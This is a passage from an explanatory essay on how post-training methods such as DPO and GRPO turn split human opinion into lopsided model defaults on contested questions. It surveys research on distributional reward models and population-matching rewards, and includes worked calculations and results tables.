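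A model that is nearly certain about one version of a question may also change its answer when the question is altered. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often four models changed their verdict when the researchers altered a scenario. Even when a model's repeated verdicts on a scenario were nearly unanimous, with a normalised entropy of 0.05, the estimated chance of a change was 15% to 25%. At an entropy of 0.4, it was 35% to 55%. Users ask many versions of the same question, so a default measured on only one version probably looks stronger than it is.

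### The same models before and after post-training

We can't tell from these figures whether post-training made the answers lopsided, because they don't include the pretrained versions. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on 20 datasets of human answers, ranging from moral dilemmas to opinion surveys. A model scores 100 if it predicts the human distribution exactly and 0 if it does no better than giving every option an equal share.

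Where people agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank almost linearly as people disagreed more, and it disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which is a 76/24 split on a yes-or-no question. A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97, well inside the range where tuning made the predictions worse.

Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning directly added 6.46 points, probably by improving instruction-following, and that the lower entropy of the tuned models' answers reduced the gain by 1.74 points.

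The pretrained models may do better on divided questions partly because their answers are vague. A model that gives every option an equal share scores 100 on an evenly split question without knowing anything about it. The researchers also measured the two kinds of model differently, reading the pretrained models' distributions from their token probabilities but asking the tuned models to state percentages. A stated percentage is a prediction about people, and a model can predict a 60/40 split correctly while giving the same advice every time. When the researchers read token probabilities from the tuned models too, the scores were much lower and in many cases far below zero. Token probabilities are a more direct measure of a default's strength, so the headline result, if anything, understates the change from tuning.

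Other comparisons point the same way. In *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 were further from the target distributions than the pretrained versions on every task. An older model, Llama 2, gives the actual distances from human survey answers. They come from *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), which also fine-tuned both versions to predict the full distribution of human answers:

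| Llama-2-7B | First set of survey questions | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Chat version | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Pretrained, then trained on survey distributions | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Chat version, then trained on survey distributions | 0.109 | 0.148 |

Chat training nearly doubled the distance, but most of that increase was reversible. The same study tried several training targets, and the worst was the single most common answer to each question. Training on that answer is majority voting with one stored label, although the study used supervised training rather than preference training.

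These before-and-after comparisons treat post-training as one block. *The One-Word Census* (2026) sampled each stage separately, using questions with one-word answers such as "Pick a word". For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched other models' most common answer rose from 23% in the pretrained model to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, and its answers became less varied. This was the largest change at any stage, and it came before preference training. Some of it came from the model learning to answer the question at all. In a measurement that avoids this problem, the top answer's share of the candidate answers' total probability rose less, from 0.44 to 0.58. These aren't opinion questions, but the results are a reason not to attribute all of a model's confidence to preference labels.

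*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) isolates the preference stage by running DPO from two starting points, and finds that DPO can make a model more or less like people depending on where it starts. After supervised training on human responses, DPO moved the model's answers further from human ones in all four combinations of model and dataset. When DPO started from the unchanged checkpoint, it moved them closer in three of the four. The paper measures the distance between numerical representations of whole responses, so the results reflect style as well as opinion.

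### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

Label agreement may not explain the *SimBench* curve, because preference labels are only one of several influences on a released model. The model has also learned to imitate example answers, which may come from a few writers or from another model, and its developer may have written policies on contested topics. The pretrained model has leanings of its own, and it may already be more confident where people agree, because the text it learned from reflects that agreement. Human consensus and model confidence could therefore be correlated without any preference training.

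Comparing two post-trained versions of a model can suggest that post-training matters, but it can't identify which part is responsible. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compared instruction-tuned and reasoning-tuned OLMo 3 models and found that the choice of post-training, together with model size, changed the gap between what the models said a person should do and what they said the person would do.

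Measured defaults can match the theory by coincidence. For a 55% majority at $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that favors neither answer, the formula for the optimum gives an 88% default, close to the lopsidedness that Russo and colleagues measured on evenly split dilemmas. But nobody outside the companies knows the labels or the $\beta$ behind those models, so the match is very weak evidence for the theory.

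A proper test would keep the prompts, answers, reference model and training settings fixed, and vary only how often the raters agree. Suppose each pair has 20 labels, and the dataset has four versions in which 12, 16, 19 or 20 of those labels favor honesty. The researchers would train a model on each version, then repeat this with the majority on the other side, so that the model's own leaning cancels out. They would measure $h$ on the training pairs and how often each model advises honesty on new wordings.

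For one pair under plain gradient descent, the theory makes a fairly sharp prediction. DPO's slope at the start is proportional to the majority's share minus one half, so a 60% majority moves the model a fifth as fast as unanimous labels do. At $\beta=0.1$, take the amount of training that brings an even split to 99% with unanimous labels:

| Labels for honesty | Default at that point | Default at the optimum |
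|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 71% | 98.3% |
| 16 of 20 | 94% | 99.9999% |
| 19 of 20 | 98.4% | practically 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 99% | no finite optimum |

These are calculations, not published results. If the theory is right, the models trained on labels with 60% and 80% agreement should differ greatly, while those trained at 95% and 100% should hardly differ. If all four models behave the same, label agreement matters less than the supervised data or the pretrained model's existing tendencies.

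The same design could test whether the way labels are stored makes people seem to agree more than they did. The 12-to-8 split could be stored as 20 labels per pair, as one label on each of 20 similar pairs, or as a majority vote. The flipped-label experiments described earlier come close to this test, but they measured which model wrote better answers, not how often a model gave a particular answer.

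### Rewards that record the disagreement

Soft labels record the share of raters on each side but not who disagreed or how much they cared. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data "hidden context". In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on the users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less.

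This can leave users worse off on average. Suppose 80% of users are wealthy and lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant would benefit users by 1.2 units on average. The labels would still favour leaving it out by four to one, because a comparison records only which answer someone prefers, not by how much.

Distributional preference learning trains a reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The predicted range was wide where the two aims conflicted. Penalising answers with a wide range also made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's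 safety training.

But a reward model that predicts a range does not by itself produce a moderate default. If the developer averages the range into one score and trains on that score, $\beta$ amplifies the difference between averages as before.

Another approach learns separate rewards for different kinds of rater. In Chen and colleagues' method, PAL, each rater has an ideal point in a space of answers and prefers the answer closer to it. Each ideal point is a weighted mixture of a few shared prototypes, so the model needs only a handful of comparisons to estimate a new person's ideal point. The method requires knowing which labels came from the same rater. It also helps less with defaults, because a trained default is what the model does when it knows nothing about the user. For a new user with no comparisons, the researchers suggest averaging over everyone the model has seen.

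In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) learn a set of reward functions without group labels. Their algorithm shuffles the preferences and goes through them in order, discarding the candidate reward functions that fail each one, until one candidate is left. Different shuffles favour different sides of a disagreement, so repeated rounds yield a varied set.

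They also point out that a separate predicted range for each answer doesn't show whether the same users like both answers. Suppose half of all users like answer A and half like answer B. If the same half likes both, a conversation containing both answers gives the other half nothing they like, whereas if different halves like them, every user gets one answer they like. The predicted ranges are identical in both cases. The difference matters for sequences of decisions, but much less for a single reply.

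Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, leave the trained model alone. They sample several answers and pick one using a score that punishes disagreement,

$$-\frac1a\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-aR}\big],$$

where $R$ is a random rater's satisfaction and $a$ sets how heavily low ratings count. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $a$.) Suppose blunt honesty about the novel earns 1 from 60% of raters and −1 from the rest, while a gentler reply earns 0.1 from everyone. Honesty has the higher average, 0.2 against 0.1. With $a=1$, however, its score is −0.27 and the gentler reply's is still 0.1, so the gentler reply wins.

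On the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement, one version of the method raised the average human rating from 7.62 to 8.34 and cut the spread between raters from 1.00 to 0.65. Different raters did the selecting and the judging, which makes the result more believable. Without human ratings to select with, Zou and colleagues reword each answer and measure how much a reward model's score changes. The size of this change correlates with human disagreement at 0.65, or 0.41 after adjusting for length and average reward.

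These gains come from finding answers that fewer people dislike. A user who asks about the novel gets the least controversial advice, which may be useful, but doesn't learn about the 60/40 split. The method could even strengthen a default if the same bland reply is chosen every time.

### Training toward a population's answers

One can also reward the model for matching the distribution itself. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, did this with GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the answers people gave in many countries. Qwen3.5-9B had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. For a sampled answer $y_k$, the reward was

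$$r_k=2\,t(y_k)-\big(\text{share of the group's other answers that match } y_k\big),$$

where $t$ is the distribution of answers in that country. The first term favours popular answers and the second penalises crowding. Averaged over groups, the reward is highest when the model's answers have the same distribution as the survey.

Ordinary GRPO nevertheless turns this reward into a push toward the majority answer. For example, on a question with a 60/40 split, GRPO might sample answers in groups of two. If both answers are the same, they earn the same reward, so subtracting the group's mean leaves zero and the pair has no effect. If they differ, the majority answer earns 1.2 and the minority answer 0.8, so training makes the majority answer more probable. Only the pairs that differ affect training, so the model ends up always giving the majority answer.

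Crowding also lowers the rewards of the other answers in the group, which is a problem because GRPO compares each answer with those rewards. Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which credits an answer with its effect on the whole group's reward. A pair of different answers earns a total of 2.0, a pair of majority answers earns 0.4 and a pair of minority answers earns −0.4. The average total is highest when the model gives the majority answer 60% of the time.

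They trained for 200 steps and tested on 510 questions the model had not seen. The next table compares their measured errors with the theoretical end points, calculated here for two-option questions using their formula. REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient, with a baseline that doesn't depend on the group.

| Method | Samples per question | End point, 60/40 question | End point, 80/20 question | Measured error |
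|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | – | 0.197 |
| GRPO | 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.491 |
| GRPO | 4 | 80% | 100% | 0.181 |
| GRPO | 8 | 73% | 100% | 0.179 |
| REINFORCE | any | 70% | 100% | 0.131 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 60% | 80% | 0.081 |
| Team-GRPO | 4 | 60% | 80% | 0.074 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 60% | 80% | 0.077 |

The error is the squared distance between the model's distribution and the survey's. On a two-option question, an error of 0.491 would mean being off by 50 percentage points, 0.197 by 31 and 0.08 by 20. So GRPO with two samples left the model much further from human opinion than no training did, and even Team-GRPO is a fairly rough match. The two-sample GRPO model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time on 97% of the test items.

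Advantage normalisation didn't help, with an error of 0.508 for groups of two and 0.207 for groups of four. A heavier penalty for crowding does help in larger groups. According to the theory, tripling it in groups of four gives GRPO the same end point as Team-GRPO, but no multiplier works for groups of two, where the penalty cancels completely.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can preserve a known split, even on new questions. The result is narrow, though, because the model was playing a random member of a population and answering with one letter. To do the same for advice about the novel, a developer would have to sort free-text replies into kinds and know what share of people favours each. The runs also had no KL penalty, which would pull the end points toward the reference model.

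### Near certainty or a spread of views

Whether a model should reproduce a split depends on the question. If 2% of raters choose a cruel answer, out of malice or carelessness, a model that matched them would give cruel advice in 20,000 of every million conversations. The same goes for help with serious crimes and for factual errors that many people believe. In these cases, a developer has good reason to want amplification, which makes the default much stronger than the raters' agreement.

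The case for varied answers is strongest where people disagree for good reasons. Russo and colleagues cite research suggesting that people facing an ambiguous moral choice benefit from hearing several points of view. They also suspect that people rely on advice most for such choices, since few need it when the answer is obvious. If millions of people ask the same model about an ambiguous choice and get the same answer, one side of a reasonable disagreement gradually disappears from the advice they hear.

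However, sampling answers in proportion to opinion is an odd remedy for this, because each user still hears one view, chosen at random, and someone who asks twice may get opposite advice with no explanation. The result also depends on whose opinions are used. Gao and colleagues warn that a model trained this way reproduces a population's disagreements, so developers should choose the population with care. A survey from one country would produce defaults that suit the majority and minority there but might not suit people elsewhere.

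A developer who wants a near-certain default can use unanimous labels or a written rule, provided they have checked with independent raters that the agreement is real or have openly decided to overrule those who disagree. For a default that follows opinion, the dataset needs several raters per question from a known population, with their votes stored as counts. Training also needs a $\beta$ near 1 or a reward that targets the distribution of votes, since a small $\beta$ would still amplify the majority.

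A third option is for the model to tell every user that people disagree about the novel and explain why. This is also a strong default, but the answer includes both views. Raters who split 60/40 between honesty and tact might agree almost unanimously that such an answer is better than either, and then DPO's tendency to push the model toward certainty on unanimous labels would do no harm. But raters can only prefer an answer that is in the dataset, so someone has to write or sample it first.
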